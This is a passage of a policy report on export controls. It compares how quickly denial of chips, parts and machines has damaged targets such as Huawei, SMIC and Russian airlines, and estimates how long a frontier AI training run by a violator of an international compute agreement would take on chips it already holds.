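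YMTC could also strip its stock of new machines for spare parts, which would help it withstand a servicing ban. But each machine it stripped would leave one fewer for its new plant, and installing the rest without ASML's engineers could be difficult.

The large number of machines China already has may offer more protection. A think tank estimated that as many as 90 DUV machines a year may have reached China, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026). They were easy to get because US and allied rules banned many of them only for particular companies. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes Chinese chipmakers as "aggressively acquiring" such machines. With hundreds in the country, engineers could strip older machines for parts to keep the best ones running, if the parts were compatible.

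CSIS reports that Chinese chipmakers have also stockpiled spare parts. It gives no quantity, so we can't use the formula to calculate how long the parts would last.

### Russian airliners and machine tools

Russia's airlines have gone through every stage of attrition. In March 2022, Reuters reported that they had 980 passenger jets, 515 of them leased from foreign companies. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support that month. Most of the leased jets stayed in Russia after sanctions ended the leases.

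Russian airlines began stripping planes for parts within five months of the sanctions. Reuters reported in August 2022 that Aeroflot, the largest airline, was taking parts from grounded aircraft, including a nearly new Airbus A350. The government planned for airlines to dismantle some planes so that two-thirds of the foreign-built fleet could still fly at the end of 2025. That implies the fleet would shrink by about 11% a year.

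Passenger numbers held up better than those plans suggest. Russian airlines carried 111 million people in 2021, 95 million in 2022, 105 million in 2023 and about 112 million in 2024, according to Russia's aviation agency. The drop in 2022 had other causes too, such as closed airspace and the loss of most European routes. The recovery by 2024 was only to the level of 2021, when the pandemic was still reducing travel. In 2019 the airlines had carried about 128 million people.

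Smuggling and indirect trade slowed the rate at which Russian airliners went out of service. Reuters found in customs records that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023. A complete ban would probably have grounded more airliners, so this case is evidence of how long equipment lasts when some parts still get through.

The newest aircraft fared worst. In October 2024, Reuters, citing the newspaper Izvestia, reported that Russian airlines had grounded 34 of their 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets because of engine problems. That would be a loss of about 28% a year since March 2022. Some of the groundings probably had nothing to do with sanctions, because a manufacturing defect in one of the engine types these jets use also grounded planes in other countries. But airlines elsewhere, unlike Russian ones, could send the engines to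 the maker for repair.

Poor maintenance can make equipment dangerous before it stops working. In September 2023, an Airbus A320 belonging to Ural Airlines landed in a field in Siberia after its hydraulics failed. Everyone survived, and the airline later decided to strip the plane for parts. Hydraulics also fail on well-maintained planes, so it is hard to blame sanctions for any single incident.

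Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts for weapons, are weaker evidence of how long equipment lasts without servicing, because Russia could buy new ones. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that China's monthly sales of computer-controlled machine tools to Russia had risen from $6.5 million in February 2022 to $68 million in July 2023. Arms factories running around the clock must have worn out their Western machines faster than before the war, yet missile production kept rising. Because Russia was also buying Chinese machines, we can't tell from this how long the Western ones would have lasted on their own.

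### How often AI chips fail

The best-known figures for AI chips come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes how Meta trained its largest model of that year on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times. Faulty chips caused 148 of these interruptions, and faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. Together they imply a yearly rate of about 9%:

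220 / 16,384 = 1.34% in 54 days

1.34% × 365 / 54 ≈ 9% a year

If a developer loses chips at that rate and replaces none, the share still working after a 100-day run is

exp(−0.09 × 100 / 365) ≈ 97.6%

So the run loses about 2.4% of its chips.

The 9% may be too high, because Meta counted interruptions, not chips beyond repair. Some faulty chips may have worked again after a restart or a repair, and one bad chip could have interrupted the run more than once. The 9% may also be too low, because it leaves out some rarer chip faults, such as errors in the small memory inside the processor. Including all of those raises the rate to about 11%.

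Later research qualifies the estimate but doesn't replace it. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) examined Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and found that memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on H100s as on the older A100s, while other critical parts of the H100 were more reliable. Most memory errors don't destroy the chip, so their rate can't be used in the attrition formula.

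A developer can also get better at working around failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a three-month training job on 9,600 chips that spent 97% of its time making progress. That job had access to replacement chips. A company under an embargo might not, but it could hold some chips back as spares. If 9% of chips fail each year, spares equal to 2.5% of the chips in use would be enough for 100 days.

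### What could make AI chips fail faster

Losing Nvidia's support is the most obvious risk. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that Nvidia would not service large systems built from smuggled chips, and that it is unclear how easily other engineers could repair them. Its estimate of China's computing power doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

Repair shops in China provide some of the servicing that Nvidia otherwise would. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia's AI chips, and that one handled up to 500 a month. At an annual failure rate of 9%, 500 repairs a month would cover the failures among about 67,000 chips. The shops probably can't fix every fault, but they make a sharp rise in the failure rate less likely when Nvidia withdraws its support.

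Software support matters less in the short run. A chip that works with its current software doesn't need updates to keep working, although its owner wouldn't get later fixes for bugs and security flaws.

Failures in parts that many chips share could do more damage. Most data-center chips sit in servers of eight, and Nvidia's newer systems put 72 in one liquid-cooled rack. A broken pump or network switch can stop all the chips that depend on it, even if the chips themselves still work. In Meta's run, switches and network cables caused 35 interruptions.

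The formula can include shared parts if their failure rates are added to the chip's own. Suppose chips fail at 9% a year and, purely for illustration, the servers and network equipment they need fail at 5% and the cooling at 3%. The total is 17%, so a 100-day run with no repairs loses 4.6% of its chips instead of 2.4%. The owner could move working chips out of failed servers, and many companies make pumps, cables and power supplies. Nvidia's own switches would be harder to replace.

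Heat and age could raise the failure rate further, especially in a data center that runs old chips at full load with poor cooling. But the rate would have to be far higher to matter within a few months. Even at an annualized rate of 50%, or one failure for every two years of chip operation, about 87% of the chips would still be running after 100 days.

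## What lag do the cases suggest, and how far can the estimate be trusted?

Waiting for AI chips to wear out is about the slowest way to damage a program, while ZTE stopped most of its business in 24 days. The table lists the cases roughly in order of how soon output fell, counting months from the decision to deny access or, if that date is unknown, from the announcement.

| Target | Item denied | Months to fall in supply | Months to fall in output | Recovery |
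|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinhua's expansion | Machines and engineers | Under 1 | Under 1 | None in memory chips |
| ZTE | American parts | Under 1 | Under 1 | Began when the ban ended, after 3 months |
| AvtoVAZ | Electronic parts | Under 1 | Under 1 | Partial, from month 3.5 |
| Russia's tank plant | Bearings | Under 1 | About 1 | Resumed with other suppliers |
| Carmakers | Nexperia's chips | Under 1 | Under 2 | Began as the dispute eased |
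| Carmakers | Chinese magnets | Under 1 | 1 to 2 | Began when China issued licenses |
| Jinhua's pilot line | Imported materials | Under 1 | About 4 | None in memory chips |
| Huawei's phones, from the May 2020 rule | Processors | 4 | 4.5 to 7.5 | Partial, from month 39 |
| Huawei's phones, from the May 2019 listing | Processors | 16 | 16.5 to 19.5 | Partial, from month 51 |
| Huawei's AI chips | HBM | Under 1 | About 21 (estimate) | Unknown |
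| Russian airlines | Parts and servicing | Under 1 | At most 31, for the newest jets | Passenger numbers back to the 2021 level in 2024 |
| Russian missile makers | Electronics | Under 2 | None measured | Imports recovered within a year |
| SMIC's existing factories | Machines and American servicing | Under 3 | None visible after 4 years | Not applicable |
| Chinese AI developers | AI chips | At most 21 | Gap in models no wider after 4 years | Not applicable |

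These lags run from days to more than four years, so an average would be useless. The next table instead gives a range for each type of denial.

| Type of denial | Months until output falls | Cases behind the range |
|---|---|---|
| Daily inputs with small stocks | Under 1 to about 4 | ZTE, the car plants, Jinhua's pilot line |
| Stockpiled components | About 5 to 21, perhaps years | Huawei's phones and AI chips, Russian missiles |
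| Factory equipment, for a plant being built | Under 1 to several | Jinhua, SMIC |
| Factory equipment, for a plant already running | More than 48 | SMIC, YMTC |
| AI chips, for total computing power | At most 21 | Chinese AI developers |
| AI chips, for the quality of the best models | More than 48 | Chinese AI developers |

SMIC appears twice because its older factories kept producing while a new one faced a possible delay. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that in February 2023, four months after the United States imposed its broad controls, SMIC warned that difficulty getting key equipment might set back production at the new $7.6 billion plant by one or two quarters.

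The range for computing power would start much lower if a government could stop all sales at once, because the 21 months include more than a year in which Nvidia legally sold slightly modified chips to China. Even then, the loss would build up gradually. The speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubles about every 17 months, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), so a target with only old chips would take about that long to fall behind by a factor of two per chip.

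Each range depends on a few cases, so a future case could easily fall outside it.

### What would have happened anyway

The controls were rarely the only thing that changed a target's output. The worldwide chip shortage during the pandemic is one example. Bonnet and colleagues found that American and European chip exports to China started to fall in the second half of 2021, about a year before the controls of August and October 2022, so anyone comparing 2021 with 2023 would blame the controls for a decline that began before them.

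State subsidies bias the estimate in the opposite direction. China's share of world chip production rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute to new factories that the government had supported for years. CSIS reports that in 2022 the government gave 190 listed chipmakers $1.8 billion in direct subsidies, in addition to much larger state investments. If those factories would have produced even more with unrestricted access to foreign machines, the controls did damage that the production totals don't show.

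Subtracting the subsidies is sometimes wrong, though. If a government pays a company to replace parts it can no longer import, the subsidy is a result of the controls. The program's output may stay steady while taxpayers bear the cost.

The war cut Russian demand for cars and raised spending on missiles, so the estimated lag may be too short for cars and too long for missiles.

### Famous cases and early stockpiling

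The table probably has too many extreme results. ZTE is famous because it stopped operating and Huawei largely because it recovered, but companies that slowly lost a fifth of their sales seldom make the news.

The Chinese targets in these cases are also unusually large. The listed Chinese firms that Albertson and colleagues studied had average revenue of about 700 million yuan a year before their listing. Huawei's revenue in 2020 was more than a thousand times that. A smaller firm has less money for a stockpile and a weaker claim to government help, so it would probably suffer sooner.

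Stockpiling before an expected ban lengthens the measured lag, because the target starts with more stock than usual. Huawei's longer lag includes 16 months of continued deliveries, which a company taken by surprise might not have had. So the Huawei figures are a poor guide to what a sudden and complete ban would do.

Early buying also exaggerates the fall in supply. From March to June 2022, Russia's monthly imports of weapons parts were 67% below those of December 2021, when the country was probably stockpiling, but only 32% below the average for the first nine months of 2021.

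Expectations can also shorten the measured lag. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Threat of Sanctions* that trade covered by later rounds of sanctions on Russia fell many months before those rounds took effect, because companies largely expected them. The lag in supply would be negative if counted from the formal decision. Early and Cilizoglu (2020) point out that a threat alone can change a target's behavior, which makes it hard to say when a case of sanctions began.

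### Trade after the chip controls

Statistical studies deal with some of these problems. Bonnet and colleagues measured how exports of controlled products to China changed after each control, relative to exports of the same products to other countries and of uncontrolled chip-industry products to China. They left out measures against single companies such as Huawei.

For other countries' exports to China, they estimated the effect month by month. The percentages below are converted from their coefficients.

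| Months after the control | Chips | Chipmaking equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% above expected | No clear change |
| 4 to 7 | No clear change | No clear change |
| 8 | 23% below expected | 95% above expected |
| 10 | 36% below expected | 156% above expected |

Chip exports fell eight months after the October 2022 controls, a lag between Huawei's two figures for supply, 4 and 16 months. But the lag may partly reflect the timing of allied controls. In June 2023, when the eight months ended, Dutch and Japanese controls were on the way and Chinese companies had good reason to buy machines quickly. With a different allied timetable, the surge in equipment purchases might have come earlier or later.

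Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, was an exception to the pattern for equipment. Its equipment sales to China fell by 38% and its chip sales by 26%. Bonnet and colleagues think this is because Taiwan's chip industry is so closely tied to American companies. Cooperation from a supplier country can evidently make a large difference.

The study found no large or lasting fall in China's total chip production, which is consistent with SMIC's record. It can't show whether production of advanced chips fell, because the production figures combine advanced and ordinary chips. The trade data also end in August 2024, too early to show the effects of the memory controls.

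### Sales and production

Albertson and colleagues found faster damage than the Huawei and SMIC cases suggest. Compared with similar unlisted firms, listed firms had 35% less revenue and 17% fewer employees after one year, and 82% less revenue and 64% fewer employees after five. Their solvency did not change significantly.

The damage may appear to grow over time partly because the one-year and five-year figures describe different groups of firms. Only firms listed before 2020 had five years of later accounts. The first-year loss is more useful here and suggests that a typical listed firm suffers within about a year. Huawei's total revenue, by contrast, was still growing in 2020. Revenue fell sooner in electronics and computing than in other industries.

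The results for Russia show that sanctions can do damage even while an industry as a whole is growing. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) combined customs records with company accounts, rail shipments and government contracts. Russia's total imports of sanctioned products, including purchases through third countries, fell 27% through 2023. Output at firms that had relied on those imports fell 14%, and firms along the military supply chain had similar losses.

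Missile production rose over the same period. This could happen even if parts were scarce, provided the government gave the missile factories first claim on them and let other firms go short. So the controls may have harmed the arms industry even though the table of cases lists "None measured".

A 2007 American rule restricting exports to China of goods with military uses did much less damage to sales. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared importers of the restricted goods with importers of 18 product categories that officials had dropped from a draft of the rule. This is a good comparison because both groups had been buying goods that the US government considered restricting.

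The restricted firms' imports of the denied goods fell in the year the rule took effect. Over the years to 2013, the value of their imports of these goods fell by about 90% from the United States and by 55% from all countries. Their sales fell by only 3.4%. So denying goods can cut supply almost immediately and still hardly affect output, at least if those goods are a small part of what a firm needs.

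### Patents and research spending

Liu and colleagues also found that the restricted firms applied for 41% more patents and spent 49% more on research, although the increase in spending was no longer significant when they matched firms more closely. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications related to those goods.

Studies of more recent controls have produced conflicting results. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found that American restrictions reduced the number and quality of the targeted firms' patents, mainly because the firms worked less with American inventors. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* found that listing increased patent applications and research spending among companies on Chinese stock exchanges. But Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm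 R&D*, found no increase in research spending.

Another study, *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, reports that research intensity rose 16.6% in the year after a listing. Intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue. If it does here, a 14% fall in revenue would produce the same increase without any extra research spending. Albertson and colleagues found a much larger fall in revenue.

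Patent filings can't establish how long the lag is, because losing a supplier may lead a company to file more patents years before it has a working substitute.

### Do sanctions work early or late?

Political scientists study a related question, how soon sanctions in general change a target's behavior. The best-known data come from the economist Gary Hufbauer and co-authors, who recorded the successes and failures of sanctions over many decades. In *Early phase success and long run failure of economic sanctions*, Dizaji and van Bergeijk (2012) used these data to calculate that 41% of successes since 1945 came in the first year and 55% within two years. Of the failures, 62% lasted more than four years.

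Failed sanctions tend to last longer than successful ones, because governments lift sanctions that succeed and can leave failed ones in place for decades. This pattern seems to favor quick action, but it doesn't measure how soon sanctions do damage. Targets that care little about the dispute may give in before they suffer much.

Dizaji and van Bergeijk also estimated the economic damage from an oil boycott, using annual data on Iran from 1961 to 2006. They treated the boycott as a sudden fall in oil and gas income. Imports were significantly lower only in the second and third years. Income per person fell for five years, and the effect was no longer significant after the sixth. They argue that a boycott hurts most at the start because an economy built around trade needs time to adjust.

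Damage starts later in the chip cases because a factory that can't buy parts can first use up its stock, while a country that can't sell its oil loses income immediately. Huawei's phone business then followed a similar path, with heavy losses after its chips ran short and a partial recovery once it had a new supplier. Adjustment therefore limits the damage in both kinds of case, but a stockpile delays the damage only when the target is losing an input.

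The Iranian estimates are only a rough guide, even to oil sanctions, because the data end before the 2012 boycott and most of the changes in oil income had causes other than sanctions. Van Bergeijk (2019) wrote in *Can the Sanction Debate Be Resolved?* that decades of research had produced no consensus on whether sanctions work.

### How a violator of an AI agreement would differ

A government that secretly plans to break an agreement could buy chips and spare parts while trade was still legal, so it might be better prepared than Huawei, which built its stockpile mostly after the United States had listed it. It might also have a domestic chip industry, and it could take chips away from commercial users. All of these would lengthen the lag.

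International cooperation could shorten the lag. China supplied most of Russia's critical imports after 2022, and Dutch and Japanese toolmakers sold China machines when American sales fell. If those countries belonged to the agreement and enforced it, a violator would have far fewer places to buy. Taiwan's falling exports suggest this can work, although a member might still hesitate to cut off an important customer or ally.

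A company acting without its government's support would probably be more vulnerable than a state, especially if it rented its chips or had not finished its data center. This assumes the rules already covered the company and its suppliers obeyed them.

The most relevant cases for a violator that owns a working data center are SMIC's existing factories and the Chinese AI developers. Four years of controls did not visibly reduce their most important output. But those controls had many gaps, so a complete cutoff would do more damage, at least to the violator's later projects.

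## How long does a frontier training run take on chips already held?

A cutoff can stop a prohibited model only if the training run is still going when the damage arrives. The length of the run depends on its size, the number of chips, their speed and the run's utilization, which is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that it achieves:

days = total FLOP / (chips × speed per chip × utilization × 86,400)

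There are 86,400 seconds in a day. At 35% utilization, an H100's 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers come to about 3 × 10^19 a day. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On 100,000 H100s, a run of that size would take

5 × 10^26 / (100,000 × 3 × 10^19) ≈ 167 days

Some later runs were probably larger. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model, "probably Mythos 5" from Anthropic. The table gives the days each run needs at 35% utilization, and includes this informal estimate and a run ten times the size of Grok 4's.

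| Training run | FLOP | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips | 1 million chips | 1.8 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 167 | 33 | 17 | 9 |
| Probably Mythos 5 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 435 | 87 | 43 | 24 |
| Ten times Grok 4 | 5 × 10^27 | 1,672 | 334 | 167 | 93 |

SpaceXAI's next model, Grok 5, may also be larger than Grok 4. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) that Musk said in April 2026 the company was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The blogger alby13 (2026) reports that Musk said pre-training the larger one would take about two months. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The data center, Colossus 2, had about 556,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. If the run had used all of them for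 two months, it would have used about 10^27 FLOP. The run probably used fewer chips, because the site was training seven models at once.

The 35% is fairly optimistic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed 15 to 35% for pre-training on H800s, partly because of their slower connections. At 15%, all the training times in the table would be 2.3 times as long, so a run the size of Grok 4's would take 390 days on 100,000 chips and 39 days on a million.

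Counting in H100-equivalents adds another error, because Epoch AI converts most chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while the formula uses 16-bit speed. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a developer that can train entirely in 8-bit could in theory halve these training times.

A violator could also break an agreement long before it had a frontier model. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A thousand H100s would reach that limit in 33 days, and 100,000 in eight hours.

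### How long developers let their runs last

OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. By December 2025, a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size a month, or about one every 32 hours, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

Developers have mostly used their additional chips to train larger models, but they have also made training runs longer. Epoch AI found, based on 38 models, that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer that started later could use better methods and chips.

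The argument assumes that a developer needs the model by a fixed date T and chooses a starting date S. If progress multiplies the value of each dollar of computing at a steady rate g, the developer gets

effective computing = (T − S) × exp(g S)

Starting later shortens the first term and raises the second. The product is highest when the run lasts 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold, so

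g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 per year

1/g ≈ 8.6 months

The 90% confidence range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the current trend continues, training time would reach the limit around May 2027, which implies runs of about seven and a half months in late 2026. Musk's figure of two months is far shorter, so the trend is a poor guide to how quickly a developer with a very large data center can finish a training run.

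*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, from a 2023 mentorship program with Epoch AI, tested an earlier version of this model on past runs and found that developers don't plan this way. The average run used chips that had been on the market for two and a half years, and longer runs consistently got more computing per dollar, so most developers could have gained by training longer. New chips arrive every year or two, too rarely for most developers to gain by waiting. The model also ignores that owners can keep using their chips after a run ends. The longest run in the data lasted six months, so the paper concludes that the predicted limit is plausible, though it rejects the reasoning behind it.

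Neither the model nor the criticism of it accounts for an embargo. A violator that can't buy new chips gains nothing by waiting for better ones, and gains little by waiting for better algorithms if the agreement also slows research. If only hardware improves, the formula gives a maximum run of about 40 months. The nine-month limit therefore wouldn't constrain a violator much, and fear of discovery would be a better reason to keep the run short.

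### Chips available to China

ChinaTalk estimated in 2026 that China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1.8 million were inside the country.

| How China got them | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
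| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most certain because the sellers are public companies. The figure for rented chips is the least certain. ChinaTalk estimated a range for each known rental project, mostly in Southeast Asia, and scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The smuggling figure is lower than Epoch AI's central estimate but well within its range.

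An independent estimate gives some support to ChinaTalk's figures for the chips China bought legally or made itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. That excludes smuggled chips, rented chips, and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. ChinaTalk's figures for the same categories add up to about 1.16 million.

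A second ChinaTalk article also estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on how much computing China's AI services and training need. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second estimate depends heavily on a guess. ChinaTalk estimated that the visible work required only about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then divided by 20%, its guess at the share of all Chinese chips in use at any moment. A guess of 10% would have given 5.6 million, and 30% would have given 1.9 million.

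The second article estimates that Chinese developers used about 298 million H100-hours a year for training and related research. At 35% utilization, that is about 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP, less than was used to train Grok 4 alone. If the estimate is right, China has had enough chips for a much larger run than any it has attempted, but has used them for other things or split them among many developers.

### Chips available to American companies

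A violator in the United States could have as many chips as all of China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab about 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. OpenAI's capacity had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years, so these figures are probably well out of date.

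Google as a whole owned about 5 million AI chips, a quarter of the world's total, though it rents many of them to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so either would need its cloud providers to tolerate a prohibited run.

The next table shows how long a frontier training run would take on each of these stocks of chips at 35% utilization, if their users did nothing else with them. The capacity figures for Colossus 2 in November 2026 and for Alibaba's site at Zhangbei are from Epoch AI.

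| Chips used | H100-equivalents | Days for a Grok 4-size run | Days for ten times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything Google owned at the end of 2025 | 5 million | 3 | 33 |
| Everything available to China | 2.8 million | 6 | 60 |
| Chips inside China | 1.8 million | 9 | 93 |
| Everything OpenAI used at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 10 | 96 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.475 million | 11 | 113 |
| Alibaba's Zhangbei site | 130,000 | 129 | 1,286 |

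A violator could do the run on only some of its chips. OpenAI used about half its computing for research and half for customers in 2025, and the research half alone could have completed a Grok 4-size run in 19 days. SpaceXAI has less freedom at Colossus 2 because it lets Anthropic use part of the site. 新智元 reports that the agreement covers about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

### Scattered chips and mixed makes

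China's chips are spread over many sites, but the formula treats a country's chips as one machine. During training, chips work on separate pieces of a problem and must repeatedly combine their results, so a slow connection leaves them waiting. Zhangbei is the largest site in mainland China for which Epoch AI's comparison gives a figure. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and would need 206 days for a Grok 4-size run.

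Linking data centers could help a violator train on chips held at separate sites. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that in December 2025 China opened a network that connects 40 cities and is supposed to achieve 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. If that held for a frontier run, the distance between sites would barely slow a violator. But the 98% figure comes from the network's operators, and it is weak evidence until someone trains a frontier model this way.

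Chinese developers can do a whole training run in one foreign data center, as Moonshot's training of Kimi K3 abroad suggests. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use chips abroad for large runs because of the delay in sending data back and forth, but that would be a problem only if the run were split between countries, such as Malaysia and China.

Mixing different chips in one run is harder than the totals imply, because the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones. Huawei's site at Wuhu has three kinds of Huawei chip and about 84,000 Nvidia H20s, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. A violator might therefore use only its best large group of matching chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 116,000 H800s, enough to complete a Grok 4-size run in 144 days if they were all in one place. China's 650,000 Huawei 910Cs have the theoretical speed of about 500,000 H100s, which would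 cut the time to 33 days.

Huawei's chips may not come close to that speed in practice. Blablová and Rahman describe the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expect Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips had delayed its next model. More recently, the Chinese company Meituan said it had trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether the claim is technically plausible. If the claim is true, software problems slow training on Chinese chips but don't prevent it.

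### Power and construction

Chinese chips also need much more electricity to do the same computing. Horinger draws up to 170 megawatts for its chips and servers, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2 needed about 0.85 kilowatts in August 2026. At Horinger's rate, a million H100-equivalents would need 2.1 gigawatts before cooling, and few places can supply that much on short notice. The violator could use several smaller sites, but it would have to link them.

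If the violator has chips but no suitable data center, construction could take longer than training. SpaceXAI began clearing land next to an existing building for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had about 278,000 H100-equivalents running there by October, less than eight months later. The Horinger buildings took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation.

### Experiments before the final run

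A developer needs to know what to train before it starts. It tests ideas on small models, generates data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on the final runs of released models with all their spending on research computing.

| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
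| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The companies therefore spent between 4 and 10 times as much on research computing as on the final runs alone. If a violator had to do a similar amount of research after the breach, a project to complete a Grok 4-size run on a million chips would take 74 to 174 days instead of 17. Spending is a reasonable basis for this calculation because developers pay for chips by the hour, whether or not they use them.

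The multiple is probably too high, partly because some of the spending was for later models. Companies behind the frontier can also skip many experiments, so Denain and Wu expected them to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to tell whether it holds generally.

Training also continues after pre-training, and developers may spend months improving and testing a model. Grok 5 was still unreleased in December 2026, eight months after Musk gave the two-month figure, and SpaceXAI had planned to release it in the first quarter. Musk hasn't said which of the large models will become Grok 5, so the delay doesn't measure how long any one of them took. A violator that wanted the model for its own use could skip some of the work a commercial release requires.

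### Better algorithms and existing models

Epoch AI's central estimate is that algorithms improve 3-fold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability a year later with a third of the computing. On 100,000 chips, matching Grok 4 would take 56 days after one year instead of 167, and 19 days after two. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 2-fold to 6-fold a year, and an agreement that restricted research might slow progress. But if an agreement freezes the frontier while algorithms keep improving, breakout time gets shorter every year even without new chips.

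OpenAI's GPT-5 is a better model than the earlier GPT-4.5, but its final training run used less computing, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more computing than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, so some of the saving in the final run may have come from more research beforehand.

A violator that already has a strong model could continue training it instead of starting again. If training that model had already used four-fifths of the operations in a Grok 4-size run, the remaining fifth would take about three days on a million chips at the usual 35% utilization, assuming it was ordinary pre-training.

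Starting from an existing model would save less time if most of the remaining work were reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns from the results. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, because they spend much of their time generating the model's attempts. At 10% utilization, the last fifth of the computing would take 12 days, compared with 17 days for pre-training the whole model from scratch.

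### Preparation before the breach

A violator could do much of the slow work before breaking any limit. It could build a data center for permitted AI services, connect the chips, collect training data and run small experiments. It could also rewrite its training software, a job that took SpaceXAI's engineers six to eight months, according to 新智元. Epoch AI thinks developers can add chips in the middle of a run, so the violator could start with the chips it had ready and bring in others later.

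The table shows how much these assumptions matter for a violator doing a Grok 4-size run on 500,000 H100-equivalents. The times exclude construction, and chip failures would add only a few percent to most of them.

| Assumption | Days |
|---|---|
| One more year of better algorithms, 35% utilization | 11 |
| Last fifth only, by reinforcement learning at 10% utilization | 23 |
| Whole run, 35% utilization | 33 |
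| Whole run, 15% utilization | 78 |
| Whole run and experiments at MiniMax's ratio, 35% utilization | 148 |
| Whole run and experiments at MiniMax's ratio, 15% utilization | 345 |

The two longest times assume that the violator does all its research after the breach. A government that had planned the violation for a year would have little reason to delay that research, because most experiments are far smaller than the final run and some would be legal under the limit. Its breakout time would be closer to the 33 or 78 days the final run takes, plus some time for testing and improving the model.

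## Could export denial stop or slow a run that has begun?

A violator that needs only 33 days for its final run would probably finish before other governments had agreed on a response. A longer run gives them more time. Denial acts in time only if

detection + decision + lag < length of the run

Detection here means the time from the start of the run until other governments discover it, and decision means the time they then take to agree to deny exports.

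Suppose one violator starts a 100-day run and other governments discover it on day 30. Another starts a nine-month run, about 274 days, and they discover it on day 60. Detection could easily take longer, because inspectors can't watch a data center they don't know about, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner.

Suppose also that the governments need 30 days to decide. The United States has restricted chip sales by letter in a day, but a month would be fast for several governments that must first agree on the evidence. That leaves 40 days of the shorter run and 184 days of the longer one. The table compares these periods with the lags in past cases.

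| Type of denial | Months until output falls | 100-day run (1.3 months left) | Nine-month run (6 months left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily inputs with small stocks | Under 1 to about 4 | Sometimes in time | In time |
| Stockpiled components | About 5 to 21, perhaps years | Too late | Rarely in time |
| Factory equipment, for a plant being built | Under 1 to several | Sometimes in time | Often in time |
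| Factory equipment, for a plant already running | More than 48 | Too late | Too late |
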